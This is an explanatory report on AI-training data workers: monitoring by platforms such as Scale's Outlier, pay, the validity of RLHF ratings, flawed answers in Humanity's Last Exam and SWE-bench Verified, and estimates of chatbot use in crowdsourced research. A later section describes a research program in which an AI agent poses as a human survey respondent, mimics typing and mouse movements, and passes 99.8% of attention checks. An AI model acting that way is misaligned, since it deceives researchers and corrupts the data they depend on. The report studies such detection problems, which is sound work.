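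Scale publicly stresses that workers agree to screen monitoring, one of its most intrusive tools, but its own notice on the practice makes that answer less convincing. As Popular AI points out, the company states in the notice that it relies on its "legitimate interests" under European data protection law, not on consent. It treats a contributor's click on the browser's screen-sharing prompt as technical permission only.

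The moral argument about consent has limits. Most jobs come with conditions that people accept because they need the pay, and Scale lets those who refuse monitoring take other projects. More than half of the union's respondents had at least one other job. How much choice this gives a contractor depends on what else is available that day, and they have little choice if the only project with work requires recording. Outlier workers dread what they call the "Empty Queue", and an American student in Germany told AlgorithmWatch that tasks arrived only once a week.

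Workers may also have to waive their right to collective legal action. SOMO, a Dutch research organisation, cites a 2024 report by Intercept Brasil that a platform used by Google required this.

### An employee's supervision without an employee's protection

Uber, which now supplies contractors for AI training, told two of them by email that their schedules would be flexible, according to *Uber & Google AI training contractors tell of long hours*, a Business Insider report (Bitter, 2026). But managers would decide how many hours they got, normally between 20 and 40 a week. At least 70% of those hours had to fall between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. Pacific time, or at least 28 hours for a contractor given 40.

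Uber dismissed one contractor about a week after the job started, in an email that gave no reason. Another, recruited at $150 an hour, never received any hours. Bitter spoke to four workers, two of whom Uber had recently let go, so it's unclear from the report how typical they are. Uber and Google didn't respond to requests for comment.

Outlier controls workers' time less directly. It releases tasks in batches that several workers see at once, and the first to click on a task gets it. Clara told Carrer that she rushed from one task to the next so that others wouldn't take the work. The platform never told her when to start, but she earned nothing unless she was at her computer when a batch appeared. An on-screen timer made by Hubstaff also records time spent on tasks, and workers pause it to go to the toilet, according to AlgorithmWatch.

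Under its terms, Outlier doesn't guarantee contributors any work, and they don't have to do any task they haven't accepted. Some workers value this arrangement. One contractor told AlgorithmWatch that they chose when, how and for how long they worked. In the union's survey, 34% of respondents reported a disability, and several interviewees said they could earn a living only because they could work remotely and take breaks when they needed them. One had moved to online work after repeated COVID infections, each with worse after-effects. Mira Wallis, a migration researcher who has interviewed data workers in Germany, recalled a woman who listed all the difficulties of platform work but then said that she was ultimately free.

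Employee status wouldn't solve every problem, judging by the union's figures. Only 19% of its respondents were independent contractors, and most of the rest worked for outsourcing companies.

| Status | Median hourly pay | Share not paid for training |
|---|---|---|
| Independent contractor | $20.50 | 56% |
| Full-time employee | $21.00 | 10% |

Part-time employees, the largest group, had a median wage of $14.60 an hour. Only 21 contractors gave a usable wage, so the comparison is rough, but the clearest advantage of a full-time job here is paid training rather than a higher hourly rate. Short contracts can also make employment insecure. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) describes data workers there on short-term contracts and under psychological strain. It draws on a questionnaire that 81 people answered. Academics, a non-profit and a union designed the questionnaire partly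 around the goals of union organising.

### Low pay and bad instructions

Some critics think the focus on cheating is misplaced because it distracts from conditions that would make anyone's work worse. AlgorithmWatch interviewed John, a British worker who spent about 36 paid hours and 12 unpaid training hours on Outlier in three months. At his starting rate of $15 an hour, that comes to $540 for 48 hours, or $11.25 an hour, which was below the British minimum wage.

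DiPLab's 35 interviewees earned about €1,200 a month on average, roughly 30% less than their cost of living, according to Carrer. *AI Workers' rights litigation*, by Le Bonniec and Casilli, describes the study, based on interviews in 12 EU countries and more than 50 internal training documents, as the first step towards strategic lawsuits. The workers' accounts may still be true, but the income figure deserves some caution because the researchers were looking for problems they could take to court and 35 people can't represent Outlier's European workforce.

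In the union's survey, 66% of respondents spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% were paid for waiting. Some 69% had to meet target times, and more than half of those said the targets were often too short for accurate work. A rater at Telus, an outsourcing company, described having five minutes to check a video that might last three hours, and being paid for only five minutes if the check took ten.

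The instructions workers receive also cause problems. A fact checker in Florida guessed that poor instructions account for 75% of all unusable work. Andrew Lauzon, who rates Google's models for GlobalLogic, said that when raters didn't know something, they were told to ask Gemini and move on within five minutes, because managers wanted more data. A screen recording would show those raters using a chatbot, even though they were following instructions.

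The platforms dispute that they exploit workers. Scale told Forbes in 2023 that it was committed to paying a living wage, and Outlier's general manager, Xiaote Zhu, has said that tens of thousands of contributors earned hundreds of millions of dollars in a year. Neither statement shows how much contributors earn per hour when time spent on training and waiting is counted.

Still, poor conditions don't make monitoring unnecessary. With better pay, fewer honest people would be tempted to cut corners, but a stolen or rented account would also be more valuable. Honest workers have their own reasons to want cheats removed, since a trader with dozens of accounts takes work from the same queue. An Outlier worker in Portugal told AlgorithmWatch that tasks had become very scarce as the number of workers grew, and that some people stayed up all night to grab them. The union report gives no figure for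 how many workers would welcome stricter checks on cheats, so Pawloski's remark is about the closest evidence available.

### What critics would accept instead

The union wants employers to evaluate work with clear metrics, give useful feedback when they reject a task, and pay workers for training and for time spent looking for work. It also wants an end to unexplained suspensions, and "fair, independent, and swift" appeals. An employer could meet all of these demands and still evaluate work with gold tasks and expert reviewers.

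In 2024, Google Help contractors employed by Accenture won a contract that guarantees fully remote work and bans software that monitors keystrokes and mouse movements. Accenture knows who its employees are, however, and managing remote workers without such software is harder for an open platform with hundreds of thousands of accounts. In Kenya, the Data Labelers Association, which has about 800 members, planned its own code of conduct for the large platforms, according to AFP.

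De Los Santos and colleagues suggest that workers should also keep records about the platforms. They interviewed gig workers and designed tools with them for monitoring clients and platforms, a practice known as sousveillance. All the participants had already done some monitoring, but they worried about the extra effort and about breaking platform rules. In AI training, a screenshot that proves someone was working may also contain a client's secrets. A log of start and stop times wouldn't reveal those secrets, but it also wouldn't help a worker accused of using a chatbot.

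Independent appeals might not cost much. Suppose a reviewer earns $25 an hour and needs half an hour per case, and one suspension in ten is a mistake. Ten reviews would cost $125 and would restore one honest worker's account, worth $600 in future earnings in the earlier example. The platform would pay for the reviews, but the worker would get most of the benefit, so platforms have little reason to offer such appeals unless a union, a client or a regulator insists.

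## A third view: most unreliable feedback comes from honest workers

The fact checker in Florida guessed that poor instructions caused 75% of unusable work, but some researchers have reached a similar conclusion from data. They argue that honest workers often give ratings that mean very little, so a platform could remove every cheater and still sell unreliable feedback.

Feedback is dishonest if the contractor misrepresents how they produced it, and invalid if it doesn't measure what the laboratory thinks it measures. Someone who reads two answers carefully, has no view on which is friendlier and picks one because the form requires it has given honest but invalid feedback. A contractor who secretly asks a chatbot whether two rail lines meet has been dishonest, but the answer may be correct. Platforms use face scans, typing logs and screenshots to look for dishonesty, but a reward model will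 learn from invalid feedback whether or not anybody lied.

### Ratings without opinions

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) say in *Position* that AI labs have worked hard on how to combine people's ratings, but much less on whether the ratings express preferences at all. They start with survey research by Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. Many seemed to have no settled opinion, and later researchers suggested that such people answer to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Psychologists have also found that people form preferences on the spot. People choose differently after hearing of a "90% survival rate" than after hearing of a "10% mortality rate", and in choice-blindness experiments they defend choices they never made.

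Ghafouri and colleagues place ratings on a spectrum from non-attitudes to genuine preferences. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no preference. A constructed preference falls in the middle and depends on whatever the person happens to notice while answering. A genuine preference stays much the same when the question is repeated or reworded. The researchers treat ratings that result from a misread task or a confusing form separately, as measurement artifacts.

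They propose four checks: repeating a question later, rewording it, swapping the order of two answers, and comparing a person's ratings of different items that involve the same value. A person with a genuine preference should be fairly consistent on all four. But the checks won't detect that one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean comforting, since both can be consistent.

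The team applied two of these checks to public research datasets. In the first dataset, PRISM, people scored chatbot replies. The researchers found 44 cases in which a person scored the same model's identical reply to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person gave a chatbot's routine reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a real but unsettled opinion.

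These proportions describe only the inconsistent ratings, so they don't show that 57% of all ratings are non-attitudes. The paper also gives two very different rates of inconsistency in PRISM. The rate is 20% in the main text (136 of 683 pairs of similar items) and 55% in an appendix that uses a much larger pool (24,138 of 43,933).

The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains 100 people's ratings of how harmful various requests to a chatbot are. The researchers judged that three pairs of requests asked for essentially the same thing in different words. In 16.7% of cases, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version of it.

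### Carelessness or no opinion?

A bored worker who drags a slider without reading could also rate the same greeting 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues called the inconsistency a non-attitude because they couldn't think of any preference someone might have about a greeting. They applied that reasoning to all 18 inconsistent ratings of greetings, thanks and similar exchanges, so the pattern comes partly from their definition. They acknowledge that they can't observe what raters were thinking.

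They answer the charge of carelessness by saying that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks and rate clear-cut items consistently, but they give no figures for this. Their results for the three reworded pairs in PluriHarms are more informative.

| What both versions ask about | Average harm rating of each version | Share of raters more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| The education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
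| How to find weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| How to defeat a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

Two numbers picked at random between 0 and 100 will be more than 30 points apart about 49% of the time. If random clickers caused all the large differences on the Goldman Sachs questions, they would make up about 10% of the raters. The same people would account for only about 5 of the 24 percentage points on the reactor requests. Random clicking also wouldn't make the average rating of one reactor request 15 points lower than that of the other.

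This rough calculation suggests that most of the inconsistency on hard questions doesn't come from random clicking. It doesn't rule out subtler carelessness, since people may read a technical request about boron levels less carefully than a simple question about a bank. Some raters may also have seen a real difference between ignoring alarms and suppressing an automatic shutdown. One researcher decided which requests were equivalent, and only seven pairs were available.

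In the paper, filtering out inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The team measured consistency differently for this result. They grouped the requests into themes such as self-harm, then compared the spread of each person's ratings within a theme with the spread of a random selection of that person's ratings. The more consistent half of annotators rated harm 13.2 points higher on average. The 18.6% figure comes from simulating panels of five raters and counting how often the majority verdict changed when the panel came from only one half.

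The paper's appendix reports that the verdict changed for 17 of the 150 PluriHarms prompts when the panels came from the more consistent half, and for 11 when they came from the less consistent half. The headline figure may be the sum of these counts, 28 prompts or about 18.7%. If so, filtering out the less consistent half changed about 11% of the verdicts.

This measure can also penalise good judgment. Suppose five requests about self-harm range from asking how to support a friend to demanding methods. A careful reader might rate them 5, 20, 50, 90 and 100. Someone who reacts only to the topic might rate all five between 85 and 95, and would look more consistent if their ratings on other topics varied as much as the careful reader's. That person would also give higher harm ratings, which could explain part of the 13-point gap. The paper doesn't establish that the more consistent half was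 right or that filtering would produce a better reward model.

Monitoring could catch some of the carelessness. With timestamps alone, a platform can flag a rating that arrives two seconds after a long request appears. But a worker with no opinion may read for a full minute and still answer arbitrarily, and a screen recording would look like diligent work.

A cheaper check is to repeat some questions. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat. In their example, repeating 5% of a job with 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each adds $250 to a $5,000 bill. The check gives the platform no information about the worker's home or computer. But it doesn't distinguish a careless worker from an honest one who had no opinion, so a platform that suspended people for inconsistency would punish some honest workers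 for a problem caused by its choice of questions. A contractor who asks a chatbot both times would also probably pass.

### What the ratings are for

Whether a missing opinion matters depends on why the laboratory asked. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes three roles that raters can play. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training a model on people's ratings.)

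In the first role, extension, raters apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers don't have time to consider. OpenAI's researchers took this approach with InstructGPT, an early model trained on human feedback. They wrote in 2022 that they were aligning it to their own preferences, and they generally turned away applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. A rater with no opinion of their own can do this job well, because only the designers' opinion counts.

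Raters can also supply evidence about something the designers don't know, such as whether a medical claim is true or what the public finds offensive. Coyne puts a 2022 Anthropic project in this category, because its researchers let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and hoped to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd.

In the third role, authority, the raters represent the public and decide how the model should behave. The company has a reason to comply even if it thinks they chose badly. Coyne compares such a group to a "mini-legislature". No single rater has this authority, but a random or representative group might, if the company agrees to grant it.

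Coyne's distinction matters for the gold tasks that platforms use to test workers. A gold task with the designers' own answer suits extension. But if the laboratory wants to know what the public thinks, or to let the public decide, it needs to hear disagreement, and a gold task may remove the people whose views it is missing. Instructions can also leave raters unsure of their role. OpenAI told its InstructGPT raters to check that answers were helpful, truthful and harmless, but didn't make clear whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own standards. Raters could follow these instructions honestly and still judge answers by different standards. Coyne suspects that such instructions partly explain why raters often disagree.

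Coyne's distinction between the three roles also suggests how much harm a worker does by secretly submitting a chatbot's answer, though this is an inference and not a result he reports.

Under extension, the harm may be modest. A chatbot with clear guidelines might apply them as faithfully as a hurried contractor, and some developers openly have models judge answers against written principles. But the designers don't hear the questions a puzzled person would have asked, which might have exposed a gap in the guidelines.

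When the laboratory wants evidence about facts, the raters' independence matters as well as the chatbot's accuracy. If five people each have an 80% chance of being right and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 94% of the time. If three of them copy the same chatbot, which is also right 80% of the time, their shared answer decides every vote, and the majority is right only 80% of the time, no more often than a single rater.

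Chatbot use distorts evidence about public opinion even if the chatbot's answer is reasonable. Suppose 100 people are evenly split on whether a joke is offensive, and 30 of them, also evenly split, submit the answer of a chatbot that always says yes. In the survey results, 65% will appear to find the joke offensive.

When workers' answers are meant to carry the public's authority, a copied answer has no value, however sensible, because no member of the public made the decision. A borrowed account does the same damage, even if the borrower works carefully. The case for checking identity and preventing chatbot use is therefore strongest when the laboratory wants to know what particular people think, and weaker when any competent person could supply the answer.

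### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

Experts also make mistakes when they write tests for frontier models. In *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a consortium of contributors (2026) describe how they built Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions. The nearly 1,000 contributors were mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. They competed for prizes and co-authorship, so they weren't contractors in the usual sense, but they did much the same job as the people who write "stumpers" for Mercor. The $500,000 prize pool paid $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500.

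Contributors first tried their questions on several leading models, and the organisers rejected those the models could answer. This filter keeps hard questions, but it also keeps questions with wrong official answers, because a model that answers one correctly appears to fail. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have wrong official answers, and the models solve 80% of the other 950. The filter keeps 190 sound questions and nearly all of the 50 bad ones, so the share of bad questions rises from 5% to about 21%. Any filter of this kind tends to raise that share.

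Human review was supposed to catch such mistakes. The reviewers had graduate degrees in their fields, but the organisers didn't expect them to verify every solution in full. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that experts spent only a few minutes on each question. It describes a 2025 audit in which the research organisation FutureHouse used human reviewers and AI to compare the official answers with published literature. About 29% of the biology and chemistry questions had wrong or misleading answers. FutureHouse released a vetted subset, which has 149 entries according to its dataset listing.

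The exam's makers reply that the true figure is lower. They commissioned two audits of 200 questions each and estimated that experts disagree with 15.4% of the official answers in the public set. In a targeted review of biology, chemistry and health questions, the rate was about 18%. It rose to 25% when one dissenting expert was enough to count a question as disputed. That method and result are close to FutureHouse's. In several cases one reviewer knew of something the others had missed, such as a decades-old paper supporting the official answer. Some questions also draw on contributors' own experiments, which outsiders can't easily look up.

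The reply is a good reason not to treat every disputed answer as wrong. It still leaves many in dispute, since 15.4% of 2,500 questions is 385. The makers also announced HLE-Rolling, a version they will update regularly in response to feedback and with new questions.

Surveillance of the contributors would probably have caught few of these errors. A chemist who misremembers a reaction types the wrong answer in the same way as a right one, so a typing log wouldn't reveal the mistake. The prizes gave contributors a motive to submit false answers that no model would match, but a log wouldn't distinguish those from sincere mistakes either. Timing data might have shown how briefly reviewers looked at each question, but the organisers already knew that they hadn't asked for a full check.

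### Faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix real issues in 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the code and a description of the issue, and its fix has to pass tests it can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the company's attempt to improve the benchmark. In 2024, expert software engineers screened 1,699 of the problems for vague descriptions and unfair tests. Three engineers reviewed each problem independently, and OpenAI kept 500 problems as SWE-bench Verified.

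In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems, which its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers examined each one, and another team checked any fault they reported. The engineers found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). OpenAI had picked problems that were likely to be faulty, so that percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But the 82 alone make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 problems.

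The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that accepted only one way of writing the fix. One test required a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned, so it rejected correct solutions that used another name. A further 18.8% of the problems had tests for behavior that wasn't in the description. In one case the original programmer had fixed three bugs at once, and the tests covered all three even though the description mentioned only one.

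Three people had looked at each of these problems without excluding it. A few may have skimmed, and a time log could have identified them. But an attentive engineer could easily miss the first kind of fault, because noticing it means thinking of a correct solution that differs from the one on the screen. The later auditors knew that a strong model kept failing these problems, so they had reason to suspect the tests. OpenAI found the errors by using more reviewers and better selecting the problems they reviewed, neither of which required recording anyone's screen.

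OpenAI also found that all the leading models it tested could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions. The projects are public and developers often train models on them, so this could happen without a contractor leaking anything. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and Epoch AI, which tracks models' results, labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

### Why platforms could accept this and still monitor

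A platform can accept that honest experts make many mistakes and still defend monitoring, because spam and honest error need different remedies. Clearer instructions won't stop someone who never reads them. If a chemist misremembers a reaction, suspending them won't correct the answer and may deprive the project of a good chemist. For Humanity's Last Exam, Scale AI offered a bounty to people who reported significant errors. This was a sensible remedy for honest mistakes, but it would do little about account sharing on Outlier.

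Ghafouri and colleagues' own data include some apparent carelessness, such as a PRISM rater who gave 91 to a reply that only repeated the user's words. Cheating can also hide honest error. If several raters consult the same chatbot, their agreement may hide a badly worded question that would have divided people answering for themselves. A laboratory that wants to learn from human disagreement therefore has to know that the answers came from humans, which is a reasonable argument for some monitoring.

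It is harder to show that *most* unreliable feedback comes from honest workers. PRISM and PluriHarms are research datasets, and Ghafouri and colleagues note that more widely used datasets rarely contain the repeated questions needed to measure consistency. Whether the claim is true also depends on how common cheating is. If a quarter of honest ratings and all cheated ratings are unreliable, honest workers produce most of the unreliable ratings only when cheating accounts for less than 20% of submissions. At exactly 20%, 1,000 submissions would contain 200 cheated ratings and 200 unreliable honest ones.

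## How often do contractors use chatbots or submit spam?

Suppose, as before, that a quarter of honest ratings and all cheated ones are unreliable. Honest workers then produce 96% of the unreliable ratings if cheating affects 1% of submissions, but only about a third if it affects 33%. Researchers have published estimates at both levels, all from research platforms. Reports from inside the companies that supply frontier labs describe plenty of cheating but give no rate.

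### Spam in Scale's work for Google

In June 2025 Sam Blum reported in Inc. magazine on internal documents about Scale AI's work for Google. The article's subheading, reproduced in Techmeme's *Internal docs*, refers to "spammy behavior" from unqualified contributors as Scale helped train Gemini. Landymore summarises the findings for Futurism in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*. Scale was supposed to staff a programme called Bulba Experts with authorities in the relevant fields, but between March 2023 and April 2024 contractors from its platforms Remotasks and Outlier flooded it with spam, which the documents define as "writing gibberish, writing incorrect information, GPT-generated thought processes."

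Even a full count of "spam" under this definition would have mixed cheating with honest error. People who write gibberish have not attempted the task, but people who write incorrect information may have tried and failed, and a chatbot's explanation may be correct.

The only count in Landymore's account comes from a former queue manager at Remotasks, whose job was to approve contributors' work. The manager recalled that Scale's allocations team once "dumped 800 spammers" into the group, and that they spammed all of its tasks. Estimating a rate from this one person's recollection would require knowing how many other people worked on the programme and how much they submitted.

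The interviews are better evidence of why spam got through. The manager said that clients asked for people with certain degrees but nobody verified the degrees, and that there were "no background checks whatsoever". There were too few reviewers to track down the spammers. Many spammers still got paid, and some who lost their accounts came back through a VPN. In memos, Scale called for refusing or removing contributors from whole countries, including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela. That would have shut out honest workers in those countries, and spammers could have used a VPN to appear to be elsewhere.

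A Scale spokesperson told Inc. that the story was full of inaccuracies, and that the documents showed "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers". The claim about safeguards could be true even if the former workers are right, because the workers described what contributors submitted and Scale described what it delivered. Neither side has published how much of the work was bad at either stage. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that other files Scale left public labelled some workers as "cheating" and others as "mistakenly banned", so Scale's own lists of suspects weren't fully reliable.

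The episode is also fairly old. Outlier has probably tightened its checks on new contributors since then, but chatbots have become much better at the work, which makes them more tempting to use.

### Removals from OpenAI projects

More recently, Cox (2026) interviewed three contractors on OpenAI projects for *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*. Some of these projects have more than 10,000 contractors. Two of the three said that people had lost their jobs for using AI. One of them saw it "all the time" and said that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught".

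In a group of 5,000, someone might describe either 50 removals (1%) or 500 (10%) as "tons". The number of removals also depends on how good the reviewers are at catching chatbot use. If a project with 10,000 contractors removes 100 for using chatbots, the true number of users is 200 (2%) if reviewers catch half of them and 1,000 (10%) if they catch a tenth. The share of submissions affected could be much lower or higher than either percentage, because one contractor may use a chatbot once and another may use it all day.

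Mercor, which had hired two of the contractors Cox interviewed, told him that it immediately removes experts from a project when it confirms they have used AI to complete a task. It gave no figures. One contractor who admitted using AI showed Cox what appeared to be a termination letter that mentioned problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

A fourth contractor, who had trained models for several AI companies, told Cox that they either chose answers at random without paying attention or deliberately picked the worst one. They doubted that this made much difference, since hundreds of other people were also rating answers. A count of chatbot use would not include this person, although their ratings may do more harm than a chatbot's.

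### Summaries on Mechanical Turk in 2023

The best-known early measurement is *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023). The researchers paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk $1 to condense the abstract of a medical paper from about 400 words to about 100. Around 1 June 2023, 44 workers wrote 48 summaries, and the researchers discarded two duplicates.

To find out which of the remaining 46 came from a chatbot, the researchers trained a small language model to distinguish human summaries from ChatGPT's. The human examples came from an experiment published in 2019, before ChatGPT existed, and the researchers had ChatGPT write the other 320. The classifier labeled about 99% of its test examples correctly. It classified 21 of the 46 new summaries (46%) as more likely than not to be a chatbot's work. When the researchers required 98% confidence, the number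 fell to 15 (33%). The sample is so small that the 95% confidence interval runs from 31% to 61% for the higher estimate and from 20% to 45% for the lower one.

The researchers also logged keystrokes, which broadly support the result. The classifier labelled all five fully typed summaries as human. Workers pasted text into the other 41, but often only a passage from the original abstract. Of the 13 pasted summaries that had least in common with the abstract, the classifier attributed 10 to a chatbot. Five typed summaries are a weak test for false positives, because a classifier that wrongly flagged 20% of honest summaries would still label all five as human about a third of the time.

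Veselovsky and colleagues chose this task partly because it is laborious for people but easy for a chatbot, and they warned that the result might not apply to other tasks. Reported chatbot use has stayed high in work that involves a lot of writing. Lin (2026), in *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, gives a figure of nearly one third.

Some other high figures don't measure chatbot use. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026) describes a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question. Some may have been copying the question into a chatbot, but others may have been translating it or moving their own text. In *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, Asher and colleagues (2026) checked 928 people on Prolific more carefully.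 They flagged anyone who pasted text or pressed too few keys for the length of the answer, then compared each flagged person's keystrokes with the final answer by hand.

### One submission in a hundred on Prolific

All of these methods infer chatbot use from the text or the typing. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) looked at the chatbot conversations themselves.

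The researchers started with 767 Prolific workers who had donated their ChatGPT histories to an unrelated study and who used ChatGPT at least once a week. In July and August 2026 they invited these people to upload their records of past work on Prolific, without saying that the earlier donation was why they were invited. Of the 425 who agreed, 408 had usable records, covering 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026.

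Each record showed when a task began and ended, so the researchers could look for ChatGPT messages sent in between. They found that 12,564 submissions (1.76%) overlapped with at least one message. Some of these chats had nothing to do with the task, so a GPT-5.6 model reviewed all the chats to judge whether ChatGPT had supplied or materially added to an answer the study required. It classified 7,100 submissions as AI-assisted, or 1.00% (95% confidence interval 0.72% to 1.32%). The lead author labelled 100 of the overlapping submissions by hand and agreed with the model on 88.

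The share didn't rise detectably over more than three years, although ChatGPT improved a great deal in that time. In 40% of the assisted submissions, the worker had only one exchange with the chatbot. In the rest, the first and last messages typically spanned less than a third of the task, so most people seem to have asked for help with particular questions. But in 55% of the assisted submissions, the chatbot helped with something subjective or personal, such as the worker's attitudes or preferences, which it could get right only by luck.

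Cheating on Prolific carried almost no financial risk. Researchers approved payment for 99.6% of assisted submissions and 99.7% of the others. They approved all 60 assisted submissions where the chat showed that the study prohibited AI. They may not have noticed the AI use, or they may approve nearly everything. Either way, a platform can't use payment approval as evidence that a person did the work.

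Sehgal and colleagues' 1% counts help whether or not the study allowed it, and they usually didn't know the rules, so it isn't a rate of cheating. It also covers only ChatGPT. About three quarters of the workers used another chatbot more than once a month, and the researchers didn't collect their histories with those chatbots. Choosing weekly ChatGPT users pushes the estimate up, since people who rarely use it have fewer chances to cheat with it.

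Selection is a more serious worry. Of the 2,884 people who met the conditions for the original study, only 767 completed it and donated their chats, and habitual cheats had good reason not to. Among those 767, people who later shared their Prolific records used ChatGPT about as much as those who didn't. This is somewhat reassuring about who shared records, but not about who donated chats. Still, missing some heavy users might not change the rate much. If the sample had contained twice as many people like its 21 heaviest users, the rate would have been about 1.5%.

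### How 68% and 1% can both be true

Of the 408 workers, 68.4% had used ChatGPT on at least one submission. This is consistent with its use in 1% of submissions because the average worker in the study made nearly 1,750 of them. If every worker had made that many, with just a 1 in 1,500 chance of using ChatGPT on each, about 68% would have used it at least once.

In reality, use was much more uneven. The published percentages imply roughly this distribution:

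| Group | Workers | Assisted submissions | Average per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| The heaviest users (top 5%) | 21 | 4,550 | 217 |
| Others who used ChatGPT at least once | 258 | 2,550 | 10 |
| No observed use | 129 | 0 | 0 |

The 21 heaviest ChatGPT users account for 64.1% of the assisted submissions. Without them, the share of submissions that were assisted falls from 1.00% to 0.40%. Even they seem to have used ChatGPT on only about 6% of their submissions.

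A platform that suspended everyone who had ever asked a chatbot for help would therefore lose two thirds of these workers to clean up 1% of the data. It would do better to look for repeat users, which requires combining signals from many tasks. A client who wants to know how much of a dataset is human needs the share of submissions made with a chatbot, since the share of workers who have ever used one is almost useless for this.

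Sehgal and colleagues also surveyed 2,500 people on Prolific in July 2026. Of those asked directly, 11.3% said they had used an AI tool to help complete a study. Most of the sample instead took part in a list experiment, which hides individual answers. Participants saw a list of statements and said only how many were true of them. Some lists also included the statement about AI use, and the rise in the average count on those lists gave an estimate of 14.2%, which was not significantly different from the direct result.

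These figures look far too low. About 63% of people on the survey panel used ChatGPT at least weekly. If 68.4% of those weekly users had used it on a study, as the donors had, about 43% of the whole panel should have said yes, even if nobody else had done so. People may have forgotten asking ChatGPT a quick question two years ago, or not thought of it as help. The donors may also have been unusual. Asking Outlier's contractors whether they use chatbots would probably still underestimate how many do, even with a promise of anonymity.

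### The dispute over automated survey-takers

A bigger fear is that no person is involved at all. Westwood (2025) built a program to show that this was possible, and described it in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, published in the journal PNAS. The program reads each question on a survey page, passes it to a language model along with an invented identity and the answers so far, then enters the reply with human-like mouse movements, pauses and typing mistakes. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, the questions researchers use to catch inattentive people and simple bots.

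Westwood's experiment shows that a bot can do this, but not how many do. He cites a survey in which 34.3% of a Prolific sample reported using AI to answer open-ended questions, and an industry estimate that 31% of raw survey responses are fraudulent, though that figure isn't specific to AI. He concedes that "we lack a precise metric of the scope of the problem".

*Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?* (Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues, 2026) reported possible bots in an experiment that measured how quickly 39 Prolific participants reacted to a target on a screen. Human reaction times usually include some very slow ones, and a slow response tends to follow another slow one. Several participants' times lacked some of these features and looked more like random numbers drawn from a bell curve.

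*Online behavioral studies are safe for now* (Chetverikov, 2026) compared the data with results from a similar offline task and concluded that the suspicions of bots were unfounded. It also argued that building a bot for one such task wouldn't pay. *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, a follow-up letter from Van der Stigchel's group, accepted that the group's markers couldn't establish the presence of bots. The group kept its general warning and published videos of bots completing three typical experiments.

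Westwood and Samuel Frederick had meanwhile replied to Van der Stigchel with measurements of AI use on one platform, based on typing speed and pasting. Sehgal and colleagues cite that reply's 4.4% rate of AI assistance, which is more than four times their own figure.

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object in *Reply to Westwood* that these articles blur three different things: a person asking a chatbot for help, a person giving an agent a link so it can complete one survey, and an agent operating on a platform without human involvement. In the third case, the agent needs an account history and has to avoid checks that look for suspicious patterns across many surveys. They argue that Westwood tested an agent on single surveys and drew conclusions about whole platforms. They also complain that he withheld his code, and that he and Frederick didn't publish their questionnaire or sampling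 method. PNAS rejected the reply in May 2026. One of its five authors works for Prolific and another used to advise the company, so they have an interest in the answer, but readers can check the distinction for themselves.

Prolific also paid for a direct measurement, described in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* Andrew Gordon, a researcher at Prolific, and his colleagues ran the company's detection tool on about 4,800 responses from 12 survey providers. It flagged fewer than 1% of them, but about 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. The flagged responses were mostly worse than what chatbots produce, so Gordon suspects they came from old-fashioned scripts that fill in answers without understanding them.

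In a trial, the tool had caught all 125 surveys completed by chatbots and cleared all 124 completed by humans. But a tool that wrongly flagged 1% of humans would still clear all 124 about 29% of the time, so the tool can't show whether a rate just under 1% differs from zero. Westwood, who declined an invitation to collaborate, pointed out that Prolific has a financial interest and that outsiders can't test the tool. The participants also had high approval ratings, so they may have been more reliable than average.

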